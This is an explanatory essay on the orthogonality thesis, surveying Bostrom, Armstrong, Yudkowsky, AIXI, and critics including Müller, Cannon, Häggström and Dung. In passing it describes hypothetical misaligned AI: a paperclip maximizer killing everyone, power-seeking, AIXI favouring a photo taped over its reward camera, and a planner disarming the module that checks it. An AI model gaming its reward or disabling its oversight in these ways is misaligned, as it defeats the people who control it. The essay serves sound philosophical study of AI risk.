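# The Orthogonality Thesis: Whether Goals and World Models Can Be Freely Combined in a Self-Consistent Agent

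## Goals, world models and what it means to combine them

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable mind could have almost any goal, including a trivial or terrible one. Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where a possible agent could sit at almost any point. The thesis matters most to people who worry about advanced AI because, if it is true, they cannot count on an intelligent machine to be kind.

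The usual example is a machine that wants only paperclips, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such a machine might understand physics, economics and people as well as anyone does. It could forecast the price of steel, negotiate a discount with a supplier, and explain why other people think its goal is silly. Could it still want nothing but paperclips, and go on wanting nothing else as it learned more about the world and itself? Bostrom found such a machine easy to conceive, along with one whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Other writers think this picture is mistaken, but they disagree about why.

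### The basic terms

An agent, roughly as Tarsney describes it, is a system that has goals in the outside world, has beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. The paperclip machine's final goal is to have paperclips. It also wants wire, electricity and a good credit rating, but it would give up any of these if they stopped helping it get paperclips. The orthogonality thesis is only about final goals. Instrumental goals do depend on intelligence, because the agent has to work out what would help. For example, a machine that didn't understand lending would not pursue a good credit rating as a way to get paperclips.

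Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", whatever the end may be. He deliberately leaves out wisdom, decency and good judgment about what is worth doing. Counting those as part of intelligence can make the thesis false by definition. But the *Orthogonality Thesis* entry on Arbital, an explanatory website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking, points out that the new definition would leave the paperclip machine exactly as powerful.

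A world model is an agent's representation of what exists, how those things behave and what the agent's actions would cause. It describes the world using an ontology, which is a set of things and categories. A shopkeeper's model of a shop contains customers, shelves and prices, while a physicist's model of the same shop might contain only particles and fields. The ontology matters for goals because a goal has to refer to something. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs a way to tell, within its model, which arrangements of matter count as paperclips.

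A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For the paperclip machine, the number can be the count of paperclips. Contemporary decision theorists typically use "utility" only as a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though some older writers used it to mean pleasure. In the contemporary sense, an agent can assign high utility to its own comfort, a stranger's survival or paperclips.

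### A choice between two factories

Expected utility theory puts the world model and the goal together in one formula. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(o(a, w)), summed over all worlds w.

A "world" here is one way that things outside the agent's control might be. P(w) is the probability that the agent gives to that world, and o(a, w) is the outcome of taking action *a* if *w* turns out to be the actual world. U gives the utility of that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies probability by utility in every world and adds up the results, and then it takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities and the predicted outcomes come from the world model. U comes from the goal. (This version follows the statistician Leonard Savage. Some rivals let the probabilities depend on the action, which can make a difference where the agent's choice is itself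 evidence about which world is the actual one.)

Suppose that the paperclip machine has money for one factory. On the coast it could import cheap wire, as long as the port stays open. Inland it would have to use local scrap, which is dearer but always there. The machine gives a probability of 0.6 to the port's staying open. Its predictions are these:

| | Port stays open (P = 0.6) | Port closes (P = 0.4) |
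| --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal factory | 100 million paperclips, 400 jobs | 10 million paperclips, 100 jobs |
| Inland factory | 50 million paperclips, 300 jobs | 50 million paperclips, 300 jobs |

If every million paperclips counts as one point of utility, the coastal factory has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 and the inland factory has 50, so the machine builds on the coast.

Another machine faces the same decision with the same world model, but its only goal is for people to have jobs, so its utility is the number of jobs. The coastal factory has an expected utility of 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 100 = 280 and the inland factory has 300, so this machine builds inland. The two machines agree on every fact, including the odds on the port, and differ only in U.

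The size of the numbers in U matters as well as their order. The encyclopedia has an example about whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If a dry walk without the umbrella scores 10, a dry walk with it scores 5 and getting wet scores 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A utility function therefore represents how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, relative to its other preferences. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no decision.

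P can also change while U stays fixed. The standard rule for this is conditionalization. After the agent learns E, its new probability for X is its old probability for X given E, or P_new(X) = P_old(X and E) / P_old(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they add up to 1.

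Say that the dockers are about to vote on a strike, and that the paperclip machine starts with these probabilities:

| | Dockers vote to strike | Dockers vote against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port stays open | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Port closes | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The top row adds up to the 0.6 that the machine used before. When the dockers vote to strike, the right-hand column goes to zero. The left-hand column adds up to 0.4, so the machine divides each entry by 0.4 and gets 0.25 for an open port and 0.75 for a closed one. The machine already thought that a closed port was three times as likely as an open one given a strike vote, and it still does. But the coastal factory now has an expected utility of only 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 10 = 32.5, against 50 inland, so the machine changes its plans. Its final goal is the same, but it wanted the coastal site only as a means to that goal, and the inland site is now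 the better means.

The arithmetic allows any U to be combined with any P. Tarsney points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so assuming that an agent does this is only an assumption about how it pursues its ends, not about what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate.

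The formula has separate slots for P and U because theorists wrote it that way, so it does not follow that a real mind contains both side by side. Tarsney calls expected utility maximization a substantive assumption and doubts the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must end up fitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four standing challenges: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The factories illustrate what it would mean for goals and world models to combine freely, but they do not show whether minds are built that way.

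### Hume's two distinctions

The separation is much older than decision theory. In Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; Books 2 and 3 are on Hume Texts Online), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt. The arithmetic guides the merchant's actions, but the wish to settle the debt motivates them. Reason, in Hume's phrase, is "the slave of the passions". Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads the person to choose means that will not work, and even then the fault lies in the judgment. Someone who longs for a fruit and then learns that it tastes bad stops longing for it, much as the paperclip machine dropped the coastal site. But a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than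 suffer a scratched finger has, on Hume's view, made no mistake of reasoning. In Book 3, Hume drew another distinction, complaining that writers on morality pass from sentences about what *is* to sentences about what *ought* to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. This complaint concerns what anyone can deduce, while the argument about passion concerns what moves an agent. Both machines give the same answer to the "is" question of how many paperclips each factory would make, but whether anyone ought to want paperclips is an "ought" question. Philosophers still dispute both distinctions.

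### Four claims under one name

People use "the orthogonality thesis" for several different claims, and often switch between them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes two informal polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and a comment on the second poll may have swayed some answers. But the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals can exist is very different from the claim that a mind's intelligence gives no clue to its goals.

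We can distinguish four claims about the paperclip machine: that it is possible, that its goal requires no extra resources, that it could hold the goal self-consistently, and that something like it is likely to arise. If the machine is impossible, the other three claims fail too, but it could be possible even if any of them is false. It might need twice the hardware of a rival with a more convenient goal. It might be as efficient as any rival but, on examining itself, find a reason by its own standards to give up paperclips. Or it might hold the goal self-consistently forever, yet be something that no realistic method of building AI would produce.

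Few people deny that the machine is possible, which Yudkowsky's basic form of the thesis (weak orthogonality) claims for any tractable goal. The exceptions include anyone who thinks that knowing what is right must motivate whoever knows it. Heylighen (2026) objects on different grounds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that an intelligence cut off from values would have to search through more possibilities than any physical computer could handle.

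Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis (strong orthogonality) is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to reach the goal. People disagree about how strictly to read "no difficulty". In the comments under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposed that a paperclip maximizer with about 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent would be enough, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted efficiency that approaches 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. Christiano doubts the claim by either standard, and Jessica Taylor doubts it too. In *The obliqueness thesis*, Taylor denies that agents divide neatly into a goal part and a belief part, but grants that agents like the paperclip maximizer seem possible.

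Yudkowsky's strong form also requires that the agent have no defect in its ability to reflect on itself, so it includes the claim about self-consistency. An agent pursues a goal self-consistently if its beliefs, self-model and plans fit one another and the evidence, so that it has no reason by its own standards to drop the goal. For an agent that can rewrite itself, the corresponding property is reflective stability, which means that it would keep its present goal if given the choice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but doubts that a reflective mind would keep pursuing a goal it knew was an accident of its training. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful systems with limited computing power.

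The most common objections concern how likely strange goals are. The April 2026 essay, following the philosopher Nick Land, predicts that competition will favour minds that value intelligence itself. This is a version of diagonality, the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Heylighen expects large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to absorb human values as well as knowledge from the text they learn from. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* takes no position on how likely strange goals are, and objects only to treating arguments about possibility as evidence about likelihood. Bostrom had also distinguished possibility from likelihood, warning in a footnote to the 2012 paper that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal need not be easy to build.

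## The thesis as a claim about which agents are possible

Bostrom claims that "more or less" any degree of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal, which leaves room for the three exceptions he gives. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex goals. A goal may also have to affect an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, a computer that stores the words "make paperclips" in a file it never opens does not have the goal of making paperclips. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

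These exceptions weaken the thesis only slightly. The memory and processing limits mostly rule out unintelligent agents with complex goals, which are not the agents people worry about. The mind that wants to be stupid is a special case because its goal is about its own intelligence.

Bostrom argues briefly that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He spends more effort on weakening the expectation that an AI would have human motives. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical by the standard of all possible minds, and the two seem very different to us only because we compare them with other humans. An alien would presumably have evolved, so even it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if some moral beliefs motivate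 whoever holds them.

### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives the thesis a much longer defence. He begins by admitting that it is false if taken literally. Counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is one that a given reasoning system cannot prove if it is consistent, so the statement the agent has to prove changes whenever it gets smarter. Armstrong therefore excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

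The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. The goal doesn't even have to be achievable. An agent could want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". It would soon realize that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

Armstrong's other definitions also assume little. He defines intelligence as efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations. Informally, he says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. The agent does not need a separate component that stores the goal. Armstrong claims only that for each goal there could be some intelligent agent that has it, not that an agent would keep its goal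 as its intelligence grew.

"Could be" has two meanings in the paper. Armstrong first asks whether such agents can exist at all, and then whether humans could build them if humans could build AI. He says his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents humans could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

### AIXI, an agent with a slot for rewards

Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. At every step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to simpler ones, and each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves the weight. The value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) is then

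V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × R(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν.

K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, and R(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. The formula has the same form as the one for expected utility, with the weights in place of probabilities and total reward in place of utility.

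Suppose that only two programs still fit everything AIXI has seen, one 20 bits long and the other 23, and that only the next reward matters. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one. It predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for the left and 10 for the right. The left lever scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right lever scores 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI pulls the right lever. If the reward is 0, AIXI drops the longer program. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns in this way, by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with its history.

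AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). This is true whatever the rewards are for. If someone rewards AIXI for each paperclip, it will be extraordinarily good at getting paperclip rewards, and the same goes for poems or grains of sand. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

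One difficulty is that AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could ever run it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls this the model's major drawback and offers a computable version, AIXItl, that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Armstrong accepts that even the computable versions need incredible amounts of computing power.

AIXI's reward signal can specify a narrower range of goals than it seems to. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, the draft that Armstrong posted online, pointed out that AIXI maximizes a signal that arrives at its senses. If a camera counts paperclips and sends the reward, AIXI has no reason to prefer real paperclips to a photograph of paperclips taped over the lens. It would also be hard to make AIXI care about the paperclips themselves, because its hypotheses can describe the world in any terms, so no fixed part of them represents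 paperclips. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction. In his final paper, he refers to "measurable" goals and sets the problems of measurement aside in a footnote.

Later work allows a somewhat wider range of goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. But the utility function has to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must get nearly the same score if they agree for long enough. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. It is worth 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is awkward for a theory of optimal agents but not much of a problem for orthogonality,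 since an agent that takes the prize at step 1,000 has done very well by any ordinary standard. The camera problem is more serious, because a history of actions and observations still contains only what the agent did and saw.

Armstrong describes a second idealized agent that might avoid the camera problem. A supercomputer outside the universe, with a decent understanding of physics, predicts what will happen and advises an obedient agent inside. The supercomputer could look for paperclips in the predicted world instead of in a camera feed, if someone could tell it which arrangements of matter are paperclips.

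### From an impossible designer to a possible machine

Armstrong gets from AIXI to something that could exist in our world by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent that is asked to design an ordinary AI with the same goal as its own. The super-agent would design the most effective machine that our world allows. Armstrong argues that if it would succeed in the thought experiment, the machine it designs can exist, even though the super-agent cannot.

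Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that, for some goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A highly motivated human society with plenty of resources could not achieve G itself.
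5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce a highly efficient intelligence that follows G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of these extraordinarily strong, and thinks the fourth runs against everything we know about human nature.

The imaginary designer adds less to this argument than it seems to. If no efficient machine with goal G is possible, unlimited intelligence will not help anyone find one. Similarly, no designer, however brilliant, could write a program that sorts any list of a million items with only a million comparisons between pairs, because mathematicians have proved that the job takes more. Some machine would still be the best possible at pursuing G, but it might be bad at it. Armstrong himself says that the later claims on the list all derive from the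 first and merely illustrate how strong it is, so the seven claims amount to one. The list can persuade someone who finds the second claim absurd to give up the first, but it gives no independent reason to think that the designer would succeed.

An efficient bounded paperclip maximizer seems possible because paperclips don't seem any harder to plan for than other things. Arbital argues that the unbounded formulas work for any utility function, and that there is no known reason to expect efficient bounded versions of agents that maximize worthwhile happiness but not of paperclip maximizers. This seems right, but the argument relies on the lack of a known difference. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear improvements in intelligence. A real agent has to take shortcuts, and AIXI cannot show that the same shortcuts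 work equally well for every goal.

The fourth claim on the list is better evidence, because human societies exist and have limited resources. A rich country that badly needed paperclips could make a lot of them, but its citizens would probably want them as a means to something else. Armstrong suggests they could be motivated by a threat from some powerful being. The example therefore shows great competence at making paperclips without a final goal of making them.

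Armstrong proposes a way to turn one into the other. Someone with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. The proposal combines the gunman and the victim in one program. The victim is a human-level planner that values its own survival above all. The gunman is a simple module that checks whether paperclips are being made and punishes or erases the planner if they aren't. On Armstrong's outcome-based definition, the whole program has paperclips as its goal. Someone who thinks a final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake could reply that the planner still only wants to live, and would disarm the module if it found a way.

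His argument from oracles is stronger. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If one is connected to a human-level AI whose goal is G, the human-level AI can ask what would happen under each of its options and pick the one that best achieves G. The combined system then pursues G with superhuman foresight. To reject this argument, a critic has to claim that nobody could ever build an oracle, or that superhuman prediction stops working when it serves the wrong goal. Every part of the system has limited resources, so the argument doesn't require an impossible designer, but it does assume that a human-level mind would think of the right questions.

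Armstrong also separates two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines that humans design. "Convergence" means that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals, and "incompleteness" means that large categories of goals would be out of reach. He calls convergence very unlikely but admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which is more plausible. A commenter on the draft was less sure about convergence, suggesting that self-improvement might need some philosophical ability that also leads every agent to the same goal. The commenter did not find this idea much less likely after reading the paper.

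### Paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky's best-known argument starts from ordinary people instead of ideal agents. Suppose that aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produce more. We would also remember to eat, and do research if it would help. Since a mind can answer these questions, the Arbital entry argues, there could also be an agent that answers them and acts on the answers without payment, because it wants paperclips.

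One such agent is enough for the weak form of the thesis. Under the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would be if offered a huge reward. This would be false if, for example, the agent that wants paperclips needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless its goal is, and the paid agent didn't. On Arbital's account, any special trouble an agent has in working out how to keep pursuing its goal, or how to build a successor that shares it, also counts against the thesis and can't be treated as part of the goal's difficulty. The strong form is more interesting than the weak one because it could turn out to be wrong in these ways.

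The argument applies only to goals that someone could pursue for pay. No reward would help us control a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe, or make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Arbital also sets aside goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Some agent designs also can't have certain goals. AIXItl, for example, can care only about functions of its sense data, so it would not be easy to make it care about creating huge diamonds. Arbital treats this as a limitation of AIXItl, not a counterexample to the thesis, which requires only that at least one possible agent has the goal.

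*Orthogonality*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument with microscopic titanium cubes in place of the paperclips. For every mind that could work out how to make lots of cubes if paid enough, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. Such a mind might do brilliantly in a written ethics exam, but it would choose whichever option makes the most cubes. The supplement's general claim is a little weaker than Arbital's strong form. It holds that pursuing a goal for its own sake is in principle "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for instrumental reasons, whereas Arbital allows no added difficulty.

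The argument's questionable step is from the paid mind to the unpaid one. A person who makes paperclips for money also has curiosity, pride and many habits that nobody chose for the sake of paperclips, and the planning might not work in a mind without them. Arbital replies that curiosity is useful, and that a paperclip maximizer that understands this as well as we do will investigate whatever we would. Anyone who says that it would fall behind for lack of curiosity is claiming to know a better plan for making paperclips than the agent does. This is convincing for an agent that can work out what each piece of research is worth, but less so for one that doesn't have time to and might do better if it just found things interesting. The agent could perhaps train itself to be curious in order to make more paperclips, but that would take some effort, and Christiano's doubts about efficiency concern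 this kind of overhead.

### From "possible" to "likely"

The Effective Altruism Forum essay behind the two polls partly blames the original papers for the slide from "possible" to "likely". Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Bostrom's picture of two free axes encourages that reading. Armstrong's fallback claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, could mean that few combinations are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

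In the same paper, Bostrom says that we could predict an AI's goals from what its designers intended if they were competent enough, and that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives. He also says that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support this last claim, because the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are easy to build.

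Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that predictions of AI doom rest on a "counting argument": almost all possible minds would be bad for us, so we will almost certainly get a bad one. That follows only if we pick minds more or less at random. In Gyges's view, creationists make the same mistake when they calculate the odds of a protein assembling by chance and ignore natural selection. AI developers don't pick at random either, because they start from human data and existing systems.

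To show that Yudkowsky reasons this way, Gyges quotes him at length. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that, among all the minds a trillion bits could specify, the claim that at least one has some property has two to the trillionth power chances to be true. In 2013 he wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. The 2025 book says that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

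These quotations don't all support the charge equally well. The 2008 quotation is about whether certain minds exist, and counting possible minds is a fair, if crude, way to argue for that. The 2013 quotation is about what would happen if the goal were random. Only the 2025 quotation is an unconditional prediction about trained systems, which no count of possible minds could justify. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it differently in their supplement. They write that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another, and that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. In their view, gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments, most easily instils preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. They call this point unrelated to the orthogonality thesis. It may be wrong, but refuting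 it would take evidence about training.

Tarsney uses the thesis more carefully. He reads it as saying that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. He concludes that if agents with most possible goals also tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying an AI that it won't seek power. This is a reason for caution, but it is a much weaker conclusion than "vanishingly unlikely".

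### Trivial or unsupported?

If the thesis is only about possibility, it may be too weak to be worth stating. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called it trivial, false or confused. *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* replies that the thesis changed the mind of at least one important person, Yudkowsky. He used to run an organization for creating artificial general intelligence, and had argued for building a superintelligence because it would find out the meaning of life and achieve it. Armstrong had already answered the same objection by pointing out that many people deny the thesis. One of his examples is András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

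So the thesis isn't trivial to everyone, but it may be of little use to those who accept it. Commenters on the reply to Belrose noted that it is compatible with any probability, from 0 to 1, that an AI will have bad goals. One added that it could even be a reason to hurry, since if an AI can have any goal, we "just" need to build one that will improve the world. The reply's author answered that the thesis at least means no one can prove that AI is a good idea without considering what goals it will have.

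A commenter on the Arbital entry raised a subtler worry, that the thesis might be trivial. Defenders usually exclude circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from the goals a powerful agent could have. If they may also exclude any other goal that powerful agents turn out to be unable to have, the thesis is true by definition. Someone replied in the thread that a paperclip maximizer and a friendly AI should both still be possible even if circular preferences are excluded. That is fair, but defenders also have to say in advance which goals they exclude, as Armstrong does.

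Other critics think the thesis goes beyond the evidence for it. *A rejection of the orthogonality thesis* calls it mostly a series of assertions, starting with the assertion that there is a large space of possible minds. The essay argues that in practice there is often a single underlying mechanism for how things work. This is a good objection to arguing from the number of possible minds, and Arbital concedes that someone could use the same argument to defend minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. But the arguments from paid paperclips and from oracles don't depend on how many possible minds there are.

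### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. The premises of that argument are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. When people imagine an AI that escapes human control, they have in mind general intelligence, which is everything that human minds can do and more, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

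They then try using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis needs new arguments, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligent AI should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is no longer clear why the AI would be dangerous, since a program can play Go far better than any human without representing anything beyond the board.

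However, a Go program is a poor model for the second case. Müller and Cannon quote a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and an agent with a lot of that ability would not be limited to Go. Whether such an agent is possible is a separate question from how to build it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He writes that he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could certainly consider the proposition that killing everyone is bad, since humans can, but considering a proposition does not mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because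 that is false. Likewise, if "bad" just means "bad for making paperclips", the machine may be right to reject the proposition about killing everyone. Häggström recognizes that this reply depends on what "bad" means, and he leaves open whether there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's goals.

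## The view that a capable mind would come to see which goals are worth having

If some things are good or bad no matter what anyone wants, a brilliant paperclip machine might discover that paperclips don't matter and stop making them. The idea has a long history. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Immanuel Kant, as Müller and Cannon summarize him, thought that greater rationality brings both better insight into what is moral and a stronger motive to do it. The modern argument has three premises:

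1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently capable mind would learn these facts.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it (motivational internalism).

It follows that a sufficiently capable mind would have some motivation to do what it ought to do. Häggström calls a slightly stronger version, in which moral knowledge compels action, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his case for expecting a superintelligent AI to keep a goal like making paperclips.

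These views have substantial support among philosophers. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

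Defenders of orthogonality answer this argument in different ways. Armstrong declines to discuss moral realism, because philosophers cannot settle it by experiment and he wants to know which motivations people could actually build into an AI. Hume would deny that learning a moral fact could move anyone who had no relevant desire, a view of motivation that the philosopher David Lewis later defended. Hume agreed that moral judgments move people to act, but he concluded from this that reason alone does not produce them. Bostrom thinks Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but argues that the thesis could be true even if the theory is false, in any of three ways. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds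 to a belief or a desire, even though it pursues a goal very effectively.

The rationalist faces a serious problem, because a stronger desire could override a moral one. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily comes with "at least a minimal motivation". A machine could have a minimal motivation not to kill and a much stronger one to make paperclips. To conclude that it would behave well, we need a fourth premise, that the moral motivation outweighs the others. Many internalists would not accept this premise. According to Dung, they often hold that other motives can defeat moral motivation, or that only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational have it. Bostrom's alien mind is harder to assess, because he doesn't describe how one would work.

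### What counts as knowing right from wrong

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a superintelligence might never acquire the relevant moral beliefs. This can look like special pleading, since it is unclear why a mind that masters physics and economics would fail at ethics.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, argues that if moral facts exist, superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so they would tend to have true moral beliefs too. Believing that something is wrong is a good reason not to do it and usually a motive as well. The essay concedes that this argument does not refute Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, and aims instead at Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. Being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximizer does not make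 one likely, the essay argues, since we can also imagine a superintelligence that rejects the theory of evolution and we don't expect to meet one.

A mind that rejects evolution will make bad predictions about fossils and bacteria, which gives it a reason to think again, but a mind that cares only about paperclips need not get any prediction wrong. Mathematics may be a better comparison, since mathematicians discover truths without experiments. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. But anyone who denies a theorem can be led into a contradiction, and it isn't obvious that the same is true of a mind that cares only about paperclips.

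The argument about likelihood also weakens with every step. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of four claims, given the ones before it: moral realism is true, a superintelligence would learn the moral facts, it would have some motivation to act on them, and that motivation would outweigh its others. The probability that all four are true is about 0.41, which is high enough to change an estimate of how dangerous AI is but far too low to rely on.

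Dung thinks the original argument fails even if all three premises are true. Philosophers often test internalism by considering an amoralist, someone who gives excellent ethical advice and writes good ethics papers but has no inclination to act on any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is making a sincere moral judgment, perhaps because the amoralist doesn't fully grasp what "wrong" means. They would say the same about a superintelligence that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Dung calls this "not comforting", since strong internalism still allows such a machine to exist and only affects how we should describe its remarks.

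The rationalist has to use "learn" in the same sense throughout. If learning the moral facts means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a capable mind will probably learn them, but it may not care about them. If learning them also requires the sincerity that internalists have in mind, the mind will care, but we need another reason to think that a capable mind would learn them in this sense.

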